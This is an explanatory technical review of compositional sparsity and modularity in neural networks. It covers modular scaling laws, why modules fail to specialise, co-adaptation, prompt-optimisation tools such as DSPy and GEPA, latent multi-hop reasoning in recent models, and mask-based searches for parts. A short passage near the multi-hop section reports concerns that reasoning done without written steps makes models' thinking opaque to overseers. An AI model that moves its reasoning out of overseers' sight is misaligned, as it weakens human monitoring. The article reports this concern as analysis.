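With eight inputs, an error of 0.1 and smoothness 1, the shallow network needs on the order of 10<sup>8</sup> units and the tree needs about 7 × 100 = 700, ignoring constants. With 1,000 inputs, they need about 10<sup>1000</sup> and 99,900. No reasonable method can improve on the shallow network's scaling for arbitrary smooth functions, so the reduction comes entirely from knowing that the function has a tree structure.

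The constants hide a need for more units, because errors in the lower parts pass into the upper ones. Poggio (2025) bounds the resulting error in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*. If each of three stages is accurate to 0.1 and can at most double a difference in its input, the final error is at most 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 0.7. Reducing this bound to 0.1 requires each part to be seven times as accurate, which takes 49 times as many units. The tree then needs about 34,300 units, still far fewer than 10<sup>8</sup>.

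A function is compositionally sparse if it consists of a manageable number of parts that each depend on only a few variables. Adding two 64-digit binary numbers is an example. A table of all the cases would need 2<sup>128</sup> rows, but the method children learn uses one part 64 times. That part takes two digits and a carry, so its table has eight rows.

### Why the theorem covers almost everything

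Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, prove that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is compositionally sparse. "Efficiently" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Poggio's version of the proof goes from a program to a network:

1. Fix the number of binary digits in the inputs and outputs.
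2. Write out the program's run as a circuit, with one layer for each step. The proof uses a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time. Each value after a step therefore depends on only a few values before it, and logic gates with at most three inputs can compute it.
3. Replace every gate with a few neurons. For inputs that are 0 or 1, for example, max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) computes "*a* and *b*".

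The resulting network may be large, but its size grows only polynomially with the number of digits, and each unit needs only a few inputs.

This result is too general to favour compact models. It covers hash functions whose outputs nobody can predict without running them. It also covers the largest language models, since a computer runs them by multiplying and adding two numbers at a time. Poggio (2026) accepts this in *A Perspective*, saying that any function an AI model computes must have such a representation even if the trained network does not display it. The parts that the theorem guarantees can be as small and meaningless as single logic gates. One function can also have many different decompositions, as Poggio (2025) points out in *Sparse Compositionality*, a set of lecture slides. The theorem does not identify the one an engineer would find useful.

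It also does not establish that everything people want to predict has this structure. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) questions how realistic that assumption is for averages in real populations, such as the average outcome for patients with particular symptoms. Such an average is a fact about the world, and no theorem guarantees that an efficient program for it exists. A trained network's approximation of it will be compositionally sparse, but the approximation might be poor.

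### Finding the parts by training

Danhofer and colleagues distinguish between whether a sparse structure exists and whether it can be found. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn every function that small circuits compute when given only input-output examples. This is a worst-case result. Under the same assumption, some products of compact probability models cannot be sampled efficiently.

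Even a very compact function can be hard to find. Suppose each example consists of 100 random numbers, all +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of ten of them. Someone who knew which ten could write the rule on one line. But the product of any nine of the ten is independent of the answer, so a method that looks for correlations finds none until it tests all ten together. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

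The search is much easier if the answer is a sum such as *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>, continuing up to the product of all ten. A method can find the first term among 100 candidates, extend it by one of the remaining 99, and so on, testing fewer than 1,000 candidates in total. Danhofer and colleagues cite research showing that gradient descent, the usual method of training by small corrections, can train a suitable deep network to learn such "staircase" functions. The staircase has a longer description than the single product but is easier to learn because partial progress improves the fit.

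Examples of intermediate results have the same benefit. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studied a task in which a network must follow a chain of *k* lookups among *N* items. Some of the lookup tables are in the input, and the network has to learn the others. If the training examples show only final answers, any learner that relies on averages over the data and has realistic computing time needs a number of examples that grows as *N* to a power proportional to *k*. Training can instead start with single lookups and double the length of the chain at each stage, which reaches 1,024 lookups in eleven stages. The number of examples needed then grows only as a fixed power of *N* and *k*.

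Poggio concludes in his slides that a whole function may be unlearnable from its inputs and outputs, while its parts are learnable because each has so few inputs. But someone must supply examples for every part, which requires already knowing what the parts are and what each should output. Kästner and colleagues found that most learned systems lack this kind of specification. Written-out reasoning supplies some of it, and Danhofer and colleagues suggest that language models learn well partly because ordinary text contains so many intermediate steps.

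Poggio says in *A Perspective* that gradient descent often needs a dense network, with far more parameters than the finished function requires, to find a sparse structure. If so, an engineer who trains only compact networks might never find the compact solution.

### How much data modules save

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, calculated what a modular network gains when its modules match the task. The target is a sum of simple functions, each of which depends on only a few combinations of the *m* inputs. One might need only 0.6*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.8*x*<sub>2</sub>, for example. The network has the same form:

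$$\hat y(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\hat y_j\big(\hat U_j^{\top}x\big)$$

Here *Û*<sub>j</sub> reduces the *m* inputs to the few numbers that module *j* receives, and *ŷ*<sub>j</sub> is a network of any design or size. Boopathy and colleagues found that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with *m* for an undivided network but does not depend on *m* for the modular network.

This result depends partly on the researchers' assumptions. Following earlier work, they assumed that the number of ways an undivided target can vary grows exponentially with its number of inputs, and they gave each module's target only a few inputs. They also treated the networks as linear in their parameters, although real networks are not. In experiments with sums of sine waves, however, ordinary networks did need exponentially more data as the number of inputs grew.

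On the sine-wave task, a modular network trained in the usual way did worse than an undivided one. It could represent the right solution, but training did not find it. Boopathy and colleagues therefore chose each module's inputs before ordinary training began, looking for combinations that let the modules fit the data with small weights. They reasoned that fitting the data through the wrong combinations would take larger weights. With its inputs chosen this way, the modular network needed less data than either the undivided network or the modular network trained in the usual way.

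On a harder version of the task, the average error was 1.30 for the undivided network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular one and 0.39 for the modular one with the head start. Each network was run only five times, so the difference between the two modular networks could be chance, but both clearly did better than the undivided one. The researchers say that in practice their method still needs more data as the number of inputs rises, because modular networks are hard to train in high dimensions.

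### Why modules often fail to specialise

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested the same difficulty on about 20,000 small models. Each example came with a label that said which of 2 to 32 rules applied, such as "add the two numbers" or "subtract the second from the first". The modular systems had one module per rule, so a perfect division of labour was always possible. The researchers compared four designs:

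| Design | How the system chooses a module | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided network | No modules | Sometimes best with few rules |
| Ordinary modular | Learns to choose from the numbers and the label | Usually slightly better than undivided |
| Modular with a hint | Learns to choose from the label alone | Better, especially with many rules |
| Modular with a fixed assignment | The researchers assign one module to each rule | Best in most comparisons |

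The modules in the last design learned their rules from scratch, like those in the other designs. They did better because training did not also have to work out which module should handle which rule. When it did, some modules ended up unused while others handled several rules, and this became more common as the number of rules grew. A shortage of data cannot explain the failure, because the networks saw a fresh example at every step.

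*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why modules might not specialise. Its simplest example has eight objects, each with three yes-or-no features (large or small, square or round, red or blue) and a unique position number. The network must produce some outputs that depend only on the features and others that are unique to each object.

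A linear network has to see all eight objects to learn the whole task. If it learned the feature-based outputs from the features alone, three suitable examples would be enough. Three objects chosen at random are suitable 57% of the time, and four include three suitable ones 91% of the time. So a network that separated the two jobs would probably get the feature-based outputs right for all eight objects after seeing four of them.

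Jarvis and colleagues proved that an undivided linear network trained by gradient descent never separates the jobs completely in tasks of this kind. The network uses the position numbers as well as the features, because both are correlated with the right answers. Only a module that receives the features alone, and produces only the outputs that depend on them, learns a rule that ignores position. Giving each kind of output its own module is not enough if both modules still receive the position numbers.

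This is a strict standard, since a network that relied even slightly on position would fail it but might still work well. But a similar problem appeared in an ordinary image network. Jarvis and colleagues trained it on pictures of three handwritten digits in a row to name each digit and choose one of 1,000 labels for the whole number. Learning the 1,000 labels interfered with learning the digits when one network did both jobs. With a separate set of layers for each job, the digit part was almost always right on new pictures too. The researchers chose that division themselves and leave open how a system could find the right one.

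Qian, Liang and Fiete, in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (December 2025), trained networks on four independent functions, each with its own input and output. The networks solved the task but mixed the four signals internally. When the researchers added random noise to each neuron's output, with more noise for more active neurons, as in the brain, the networks developed four separate channels. Constant-size noise did not have this effect, and neither did activity-dependent noise in a purely linear network.

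A mixed network can give the right answer because irrelevant signals cancel out before the output. Noise spoils the cancellation, so solutions that keep the signals apart make smaller errors. Qian and colleagues obtained the same effect without noise by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{WA}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}W_{\ell,ij}^{2}\,h_{\ell,j}^{2}$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,j</sub> is the activity of neuron *j* in layer ℓ, and *W*<sub>ℓ,ij</sub> is the weight from neuron *j* to neuron *i* in the next layer. A neuron with activity 3 and outgoing weights 2 and 1 adds 3² × (2² + 1²) = 45 to the penalty. The penalty is therefore largest for active neurons with strong connections to the next layer.

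The penalty helps the network learn the modules but does not reduce the amount of data it needs. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input makes no difference. If examples have to be within a tenth of the input range of one another in every direction, Qian and colleagues' estimate implies that going from four inputs to eight multiplies the data needed by 20,000. In their experiments, the data needed also grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A network designed in advance to keep the functions separate could learn all eight from about as many examples as one function requires.

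Networks do need less data when people build the modules in beforehand. In another experiment, networks had to learn a bell-shaped surface over two inputs, exp(−2(*x*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>²)), from only the points where both inputs had the same sign. A network with a separate module for each input usually learned the squares of the two inputs and got the unseen half of the surface right, while undivided networks made much larger errors there. But in two or three of twenty runs, the modular network found another pair of functions that fitted the training data equally well and failed on the unseen half.

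These experiments support the claim that modules reduce the data needed when people already know how the task divides, which is narrower than what advocates of modularity usually claim. If training has to discover the division, that can take as much data as the modules would have saved. Undivided networks also sometimes generalise well, and experiments on such small tasks can't rule out that large ones do too.

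### Passing corrections from one part to another

When people know the division, they still have to decide whether to train the parts together. Joint training depends on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each parameter would change the final error. Consider a system that estimates the price of a cable. One part turns a sensor reading *x* into a length *z* = *ax*, and another turns the length into a price *y* = *bz*. If the correct price is *t* and the error is (*y* − *t*)², the gradients are

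$$\frac{\partial (y-t)^2}{\partial a}=2(y-t)\,b\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial (y-t)^2}{\partial b}=2(y-t)\,z$$

The gradient for *a* includes the factor *b* because *b* determines how much the estimated price changes with the length. With a reading of 1, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the system estimates £6. If the correct price is £5, the gradients are 6 for *a* and 4 for *b*, so training reduces both *a* and *b*. The same calculation works across any number of large networks, provided that they pass numbers to each other and small changes in those numbers have small effects.

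Passing text between the parts breaks this chain. Suppose the part that transcribes spoken French gives "pain" (bread) a score of 2.1 and "bain" (bath) a score of 1.9. It writes "pain", and the translator produces a sentence about bread. If the speaker said "bain", training should raise the score for "bain". But raising it by 0.01 leaves the French text unchanged, so the English does not change either and the gradient is zero. The translation changes only when the score for "bain" passes 2.1 and the transcriber writes "bain" instead.

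Engineers can avoid this by passing the scores themselves, or other internal signals, instead of the chosen words. Connectors between frozen networks do this, but people can no longer read what passes between the parts. Another option is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries several transcriptions and training makes the ones that led to better translations more likely. This keeps text as the link between the parts but usually takes many runs, because a single score for the final English gives little information about which of a hundred French words was wrong. The problem comes from the interface, so it affects models of any size.

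Size does affect the memory that training needs. A common method keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter it trains: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. For two networks with 7 billion parameters each, this gives:

| What the engineers train | Memory, excluding stored signals |
|---|---|
| Both networks | 224 GB |
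| One network, with the other frozen | 126 GB |
| Only a connector with 4.2 million parameters | About 28 GB |

Training also has to store many of the networks' intermediate signals, which can require much more memory. An undivided network with 14 billion parameters would need the same 224 GB as two networks with 7 billion each, so dividing a network saves no memory if all the pieces are trained at once. Training them separately does save memory. Ten networks with 7 billion parameters each would need 1,120 GB together, but only 112 GB at a time if engineers could train each one alone. Engineers can spread the larger amount over many machines, so joint training is possible but expensive.

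### How parts lose their intended meaning

Joint training also has a less visible drawback, because it can make a correct part less accurate. In the cable example, suppose the sensor part correctly gives the length as 2 metres, and the only mistake is a price of £3 per metre instead of £2.50. The gradients still change the sensor part more than the price part, because they depend on how each parameter affects the final price and contain no information about the true length.

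If training continues in small steps, it ends with *a* at about 1.76 and *b* at about 2.84. Their product is 5, so the system gives exactly the right price. But the first part now reports a 2-metre cable as 1.76 metres, so the number still labelled "length" in the interface no longer represents length. The second part offsets this error with a price per metre that is too high. If someone later replaces the second part with one that has the correct price per metre, the estimate falls to £4.39.

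Researchers call this co-adaptation, and compactness does not prevent it, since each part here has only one parameter. Jarvis and colleagues describe the same effect in two larger modular designs, Recurrent Independent Mechanisms and Compositional Recursive Learners, whose modules worked consistently only with the modules they had trained alongside. They also report that neural module networks, which assemble modules to suit each question, needed strong extra constraints in training before the modules learned their intended functions. Without those constraints, a system designed as separate modules may still have none that can be reused elsewhere.

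The obvious remedy is to train the interface as well as the final answer. If the cable data included correct lengths, an extra penalty for wrong lengths would keep *a* at 2, and the price part would have to correct its own mistake. Someone must again specify what the part should output. This can also reduce performance, because the intermediate result people choose may not be the most useful one. A translator might do better with several possible words from the transcriber, and how likely each is, than with one confident guess. Engineers who never plan to replace a part may reasonably prefer the better final result.

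### Freezing parts and rewriting prompts

Freezing is a simpler way to preserve an interface. If the engineers freeze the sensor part at 2 metres, training moves the price to £2.50 and both parts are right. If they instead freeze the price at the wrong value of £3, training changes the sensor part to report 1.67 metres. So freezing preserves whatever a part currently does, including its mistakes. In the FlexOlmo and BAR experiments, freezing kept separately trained experts compatible but could also stop an expert from learning a new skill.

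Engineers can also leave every parameter alone and change the instructions that each language model receives. This suits systems whose parts exchange text, and it works even when a company sells access to a model without revealing its parameters. Three well-known tools automate the search for better instructions:

- **DSPy**, a programming framework that researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023, lets a programmer declare the inputs and outputs of each part and supply a score for the final answer. It runs the system on training examples and can reuse the steps of successful runs as worked examples in the parts' prompts. Some of its search methods also try out different instructions.
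- **TextGrad** (2024) uses a language model to criticise the final answer, then works backwards, turning that criticism into suggestions for each earlier part. Its developers call these suggestions textual gradients. The comparison is loose, because a true gradient gives the exact effect of a very small change, while a written suggestion may be wrong.
- **GEPA** (2025) gives a language model the full record of several runs, including any error messages, and asks it to propose a better prompt for one part. It keeps candidates that do best on at least one training example, even if their average is lower, so that later versions can build on different strengths.

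The GEPA paper compares its method with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes a model's parameters. GEPA scored up to about 20 percentage points higher and needed up to 35 times fewer runs, probably because a written record contains much more information than a single score. If a search returned nothing because the query misspelt a name, a language model can find the mistake in the record, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the failed run's score. The comparison used a model with 8 billion parameters and a limited set of tasks, so it does not show that rewriting prompts always beats training.

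These tools suggest that people can improve a composed system even if its parts aren't compact. GEPA changes a few paragraphs of prompt text without changing the model's billions of parameters. But it needs a model capable enough to diagnose failures, and even the best models in Zheng and colleagues' tests often misdiagnosed them. A wrong diagnosis wastes some computing time, but GEPA tests each new prompt before keeping it.

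Prompts can co-adapt just as parameters can. If a tool optimizes the transcriber's prompt only for the quality of the final English, it may choose a prompt that produces odd French suited to one translator. An engineer can read the prompt and the French and notice the problem, which is much harder with a vector of 4,096 numbers. But a prompt that compensates for one translator's quirks may not suit another, so replacing the translator could mean searching for the transcriber's prompt again.

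## Whether one large network learns separable, reusable parts

Engineers who train several parts together must choose the parts and often supply examples of what each should output. They could avoid much of this work if a large undivided network developed suitable parts by itself. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine its behaviour and its structure separately, because a network may handle new combinations of familiar elements correctly even though nobody can isolate, remove or reuse the parts responsible.

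### New combinations and scale

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained plain fully connected networks on families of tasks whose parts they knew, because they had made them. Each family has *M* modules, and each task combines up to *K* of them. In the main experiments a module is a table of weights Θ<sub>k</sub>, and a task is the function

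$$f_z(x)=\Omega\,\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k z_k\Theta_k x\Big)$$

Here *z*<sub>k</sub> is zero for a module that the task leaves out and between 0.5 and 1 for one that it includes, and Ω is the same for every task. Choosing three of the sixteen modules gives 560 combinations, and each nonzero *z*<sub>k</sub> can take six values, which makes 120,960 tasks. The network receives the input *x* and a description of the task, and must predict the output. The researchers kept some tasks out of training and scored the network on those using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

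Scores on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks and, given enough data, with network size. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The effect of size is a little surprising, since a larger network can memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that networks tend towards simple solutions and that, in a large family, the general rule is far simpler than a list of tasks. They prove that a network can approximate every task in such a family to within ε using on the order of 1/√ε + *M* neurons. Going from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960, but only doubles *M*. Like the theorems on compositional sparsity, this one shows that a good solution exists, but not whether training will find it.

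The training tasks also had to cover the family properly. Performance dropped when some modules appeared only rarely, although a few very common modules did no harm. It also matters which modules appear together. Suppose that one restaurant serves pasta or pizza with cake or ice cream, another serves curry or stew with fruit or yoghurt, and a network has to learn the price of each dish from the totals. If we add £1 to the second restaurant's main courses and take £1 off its desserts, every recorded total stays the same, but the predicted price of pasta with fruit falls by £1. No network, however large, could tell from the records which prices are right. Redhardt and colleagues show that the same kind of ambiguity arises in their tasks if one group of modules never appears together with the rest.

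The form of the task description mattered much less. Networks with enough capacity scored between 0.95 and 1.00 whether the description was a sentence, a scrambled code or a handful of worked examples. With worked examples, a linear decoder could not identify the task's modules from the description itself, but it could from the network's third layer, with an R² of 0.90. Across many networks, those whose modules were easiest to decode generalised best. The researchers found a similar pattern in four image generators, which they asked for images such as an animal in a hat with fruit for eyes. How well a decoder could identify the requested elements accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success between kinds of request.

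This is good evidence that successful networks represent which elements a task involves. But even if a decoder can identify that a task uses modules 3 and 7, the computation for module 3 could still be spread over the whole network. The main experiments also used artificial data, because the researchers needed to know exactly which combinations training covered. Nobody knows this for ordinary text and pictures, and Redhardt and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models still did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones.

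### What adding up cannot do

Some failures come from how a network learns. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analysed kernel models, in which the internal features are fixed and training adjusts only the weights that add them up. Neural networks can behave almost like this if they are very wide or start with large weights. The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, such as a colour or a shape. Under that assumption, a model's response to two components has the form

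$$f(z_1,z_2)=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$$

and the last term is missing for any pair that did not occur in training. On new pairs, the model can only add one value for each component.

That is enough to predict the price of a meal but not to work out which things belong together. Suppose that A and B are in one group, D and E are in another, and the model should output +1 for two items from the same group and −1 otherwise. If it has seen none of the four pairs below, then

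$$f(A,B)+f(E,D)=f_1(A)+f_2(B)+f_1(E)+f_2(D)=f(A,D)+f(E,B)$$

The left side should be 2 and the right side −2, so the model must get at least one of the four wrong, even if it has seen enough other pairs for a person to work out the groups.

Kernel models can also go wrong on tasks that need only addition. Suppose a model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4 from pairs in which at least one number is zero. Training spreads the work over all the available features, including features for whole pairs, which are no help with new pairs. The model's answers to new pairs are therefore too small by a constant factor

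$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

where *p* is how many numbers appeared in training with every possible partner, and *S* measures how strongly the features represent single numbers rather than pairs. If there are no features for pairs, *S* is 0.5 and the model is exactly right. With *S* = 0.4 and *p* = 1, *m* is two-thirds, so the model puts 3 + 1 at about 2.67. With *p* = 4 it would give 3.56.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in deep networks that they trained on pictures, and larger training sets generally reduced it. In another task, a context signal indicated which of two pictures the network should classify. When the researchers left a whole block of combinations out of the training data, the context alone was enough to predict two-thirds of the training answers, and the networks did worse than chance on the missing block. When the researchers left out fewer combinations, the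 networks did better than chance.

The networks in these tests received inputs with clearly separate components, so separating the components does not guarantee that a network will recombine them correctly. The theory does not cover networks whose features change a lot during training, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models. Their results and those of Redhardt and colleagues both indicate that the choice of training combinations can determine whether a network generalises.

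### Chaining facts without writing out the steps

A language model combines facts when it answers a question like "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" It can write out its reasoning, stating the age before identifying the element, which lets a person check the age. If it has to answer immediately, it must combine the facts internally.

Earlier models often failed questions that required combining two facts, even when they knew both, according to studies recounted in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). Some models retrieved the intermediate answer correctly, but their later layers did not use it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned from separate training examples, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

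One plausible reason is the order of the layers. An ordinary transformer sends its signals through all its layers in order, once for each token it writes. Suppose it stores Tesla's age at death in layer 30 and the list of elements in layer 20. By the time it retrieves the age, the signals have already passed the list, so it can't use the age to look up an element there. The network could store a second copy of the list in a later layer and answer correctly, but it would be duplicating a part instead of reusing it.

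Recent models do much better. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions designed so that always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For Opus and Gemini, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no useful information, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute. Adding them raised Gemini's score on two-fact questions from 46% to 60%. No model did much better than chance on four-fact questions.

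By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could often manage four or five. Rohan Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, compared it with the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain capital, which each version of the question identifies less directly:

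| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river through Ulm" replaces the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" replaces Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra can presumably give Einstein's birthplace, so the last drop probably comes from the extra link in the chain rather than a missing fact. The test was informal, with 24 questions that each model answered at least 20 times, and a model may sometimes reach an answer without following every link. Even so, Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

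Broader tests also show a sudden improvement. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how long people need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. The figure was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and for frontier models it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra got a nearly perfect score on the tests.

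Astra's design may be part of the explanation. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), it is a looped transformer. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes this as a network that can apply the same layers to an input several times before it produces a token. In the Tesla example, the signals could pass through layer 20 again once the age was available, so one copy of the list would be enough. That would be genuine reuse of a part, through a loop the designers built in. Subramani finds this explanation plausible but unproven, and reports that OpenAI instead credits the model's greater general intelligence.

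Much smaller models still struggle. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, then gave them three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". When asked for Bob's birth year, none reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The best got about half the answers right, but lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning early in training, which fits the finding that networks need to see suitable combinations.

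Large models are therefore better than small ones at this kind of composition. The improvement also removes an interface, because the model no longer has to write out the intermediate answers that an engineer could once have read in its reasoning. Fortune quotes safety researchers who fear that looped designs will spread and that models' reasoning will eventually become completely opaque.

### Correct pictures from tangled networks

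In one line of research, larger networks are less likely to have tidy parts. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. It compares them with networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked while a program varied the networks behind them. Some of these Picbreeder networks are very orderly inside, with neurons that draw recognisable parts of a skull or a butterfly. An ordinary network that learns the same skull by gradient descent can match the picture closely, but small changes to its weights tend to break the image incoherently.

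Do and colleagues turned this difference into a score. They disturbed one nonzero weight at a time, redrew the picture and used a model that can interpret images to check whether it still showed a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which it did. To raise the score, they repeatedly removed neurons that did nearly the same thing as another neuron in the same layer and retrained the rest, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Networks cut to the same number of weights by three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three test pictures, while those pruned by the new method always scored above zero. Apparently, which connections remain matters as well as how many. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell quickly with more or fewer.

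The paper also offers a theory of why large networks rarely end up with tidy parts. For a target made of *P* parts, a network with *W* neurons per layer and *L* layers, it bounds the share of good solutions that are compositional:

$$\rho\le\frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{P(L-1)}}$$

With four parts and three layers, the bound allows at most about one in 20,000 good solutions to be compositional at ten neurons per layer, and one in 106 million at a hundred. Compositional solutions would therefore be extremely rare in a wide network. But the argument has gaps that make the experiments better evidence than the theory. If each of the four parts has two inputs, the paper's ideal network has three layers of eight neurons. The paper says that nearly every good solution is compositional at that size, yet its formula allows at most one in 10,000. For two layers, the paper says the bound goes to zero as the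 network gets wider, but it actually approaches 1.

These results are compatible with those of Redhardt and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Redhardt's R² compares a network's answers with the right answers on tasks it has not seen. Do's score measures how a network reacts to damage, and most of Do's networks learn only one picture, so there are no new combinations to test. The score is also an imperfect measure of modularity, because a weight that has almost no effect on the picture passes the test as easily as one that belongs to a distinct module. A large network could well score high on R² and low on Do's measure. When Do's group trained a single network on three pictures, the modular structure disappeared, which makes it seem less likely that networks trained on thousands of tasks have it.

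### Looking for parts with masks

A more direct test is to cut a part out and see what it can do. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a method for this. They train a network on a whole task, freeze its weights *w*, and then search for a mask *m* that keeps or deletes each weight. In simplified form, the search minimises

$$L_{\text{subtask}}(w\odot m)+\lambda\sum_i m_i,\qquad m_i\in\{0,1\}$$

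where *w* ⊙ *m* multiplies each weight by its own 0 or 1. The first term rewards good performance on one subtask, and the second penalises every weight that stays. The surviving weights are the candidate module. Running the network with only those weights shows what the module can do alone, and running it with everything else shows what the rest can do without it.

One network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each result. The network specialised to some extent. Its hidden layers used largely different weights for the two operations, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many as addition.

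When the same operation came up twice, however, networks learned it twice, where a programmer would write one routine and call it twice. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. They then identified the weights each network needed for *a* + *b* and deleted them. In a feedforward network, accuracy on *a* + *b* fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on *c* + *d* was still 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, accuracy was 2% on *a* + *b* and 100% on *c* + *d*. Encouraging the networks to share, for instance by presenting one pair at a time, made no difference.

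Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because the network must first bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format. Ordinary weights have to move and transform information at once, and training does not easily separate the two jobs. A network with spare capacity also has no need to share weights. In another experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each new task. Only the first layer had to change, but the network also learned new weights for the later layers, and it began to share those weights between tasks only when it was running out of unused ones. This is a point in favour of networks with few parameters, since a shortage of weights can force a network to reuse what it has.

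The researchers also tested networks on commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into two jump actions. They first trained the network on all kinds of command, so that it could do the whole task, and then fitted masks using only some of the combinations. The weights that the masks kept did much worse on the other combinations, even though the same rules applied. In one case the mask deleted almost half of the output weights for "jump". Csordás and colleagues concluded that the network used special weights for particular combinations instead of general rules.

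In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion with a similar method. They noted that the earlier study had not looked for a part that performs a general operation such as "repeat". Their networks had to find the odd one out among four images. In three, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke one or both of these rules. A network might learn the two rules separately or learn a single template for the whole arrangement. They searched for a mask whose surviving weights could compute "inside", then tested those weights on images in which only "inside" or only "touching" was wrong. They also deleted those weights from the full network and tested what remained. If the rules have separate modules, the surviving weights should do better on "inside" than on "touching", and the rest of the network should do better on "touching".

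They ran this test on 16 combinations of network and rule, using two image networks with three pairs of rules and a small language model with two kinds of grammatical agreement. In all 16, the surviving weights did significantly better on the rule they had been selected for. The deletion test is more demanding because the rest of the network must still work, and it gave a significant difference in eight of the 16. One network seemed to have a compact module for "touching" but to spread the counting of shapes more widely.

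A search over millions of weights may be able to assemble a working part from a network that never had one, so Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. This check weakened three of the six results from their main image network, including both results for "inside" and "touching", because the trained network did not differ significantly from a random one. The other results passed the check. The language model had more consistent modules when it had first learned from general text, but similar preparation made no clear difference to the image networks.

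The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that networks often use partly separate weights for different operations. Only Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network uses the same weights when it needs the same operation in two places, and they found that it did not. An engineer might therefore be able to remove a skill from such a network, but would probably not find a single copy of it to repair. Both studies used networks far smaller than current language models and could find only the parts the researchers had thought to look for.

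### Making parts where training did not

People can also divide a trained network along lines they choose. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, split image classifiers into modules, smaller networks that each recognise one class. A classifier for the ten digits becomes ten modules, and the module with the highest score determines the answer. They tested the method on pictures of digits, letters, clothes and Japanese characters. Engineers could combine modules from different classifiers, or replace a weak module with a better one, without retraining. The combined classifiers were about as accurate as the originals.

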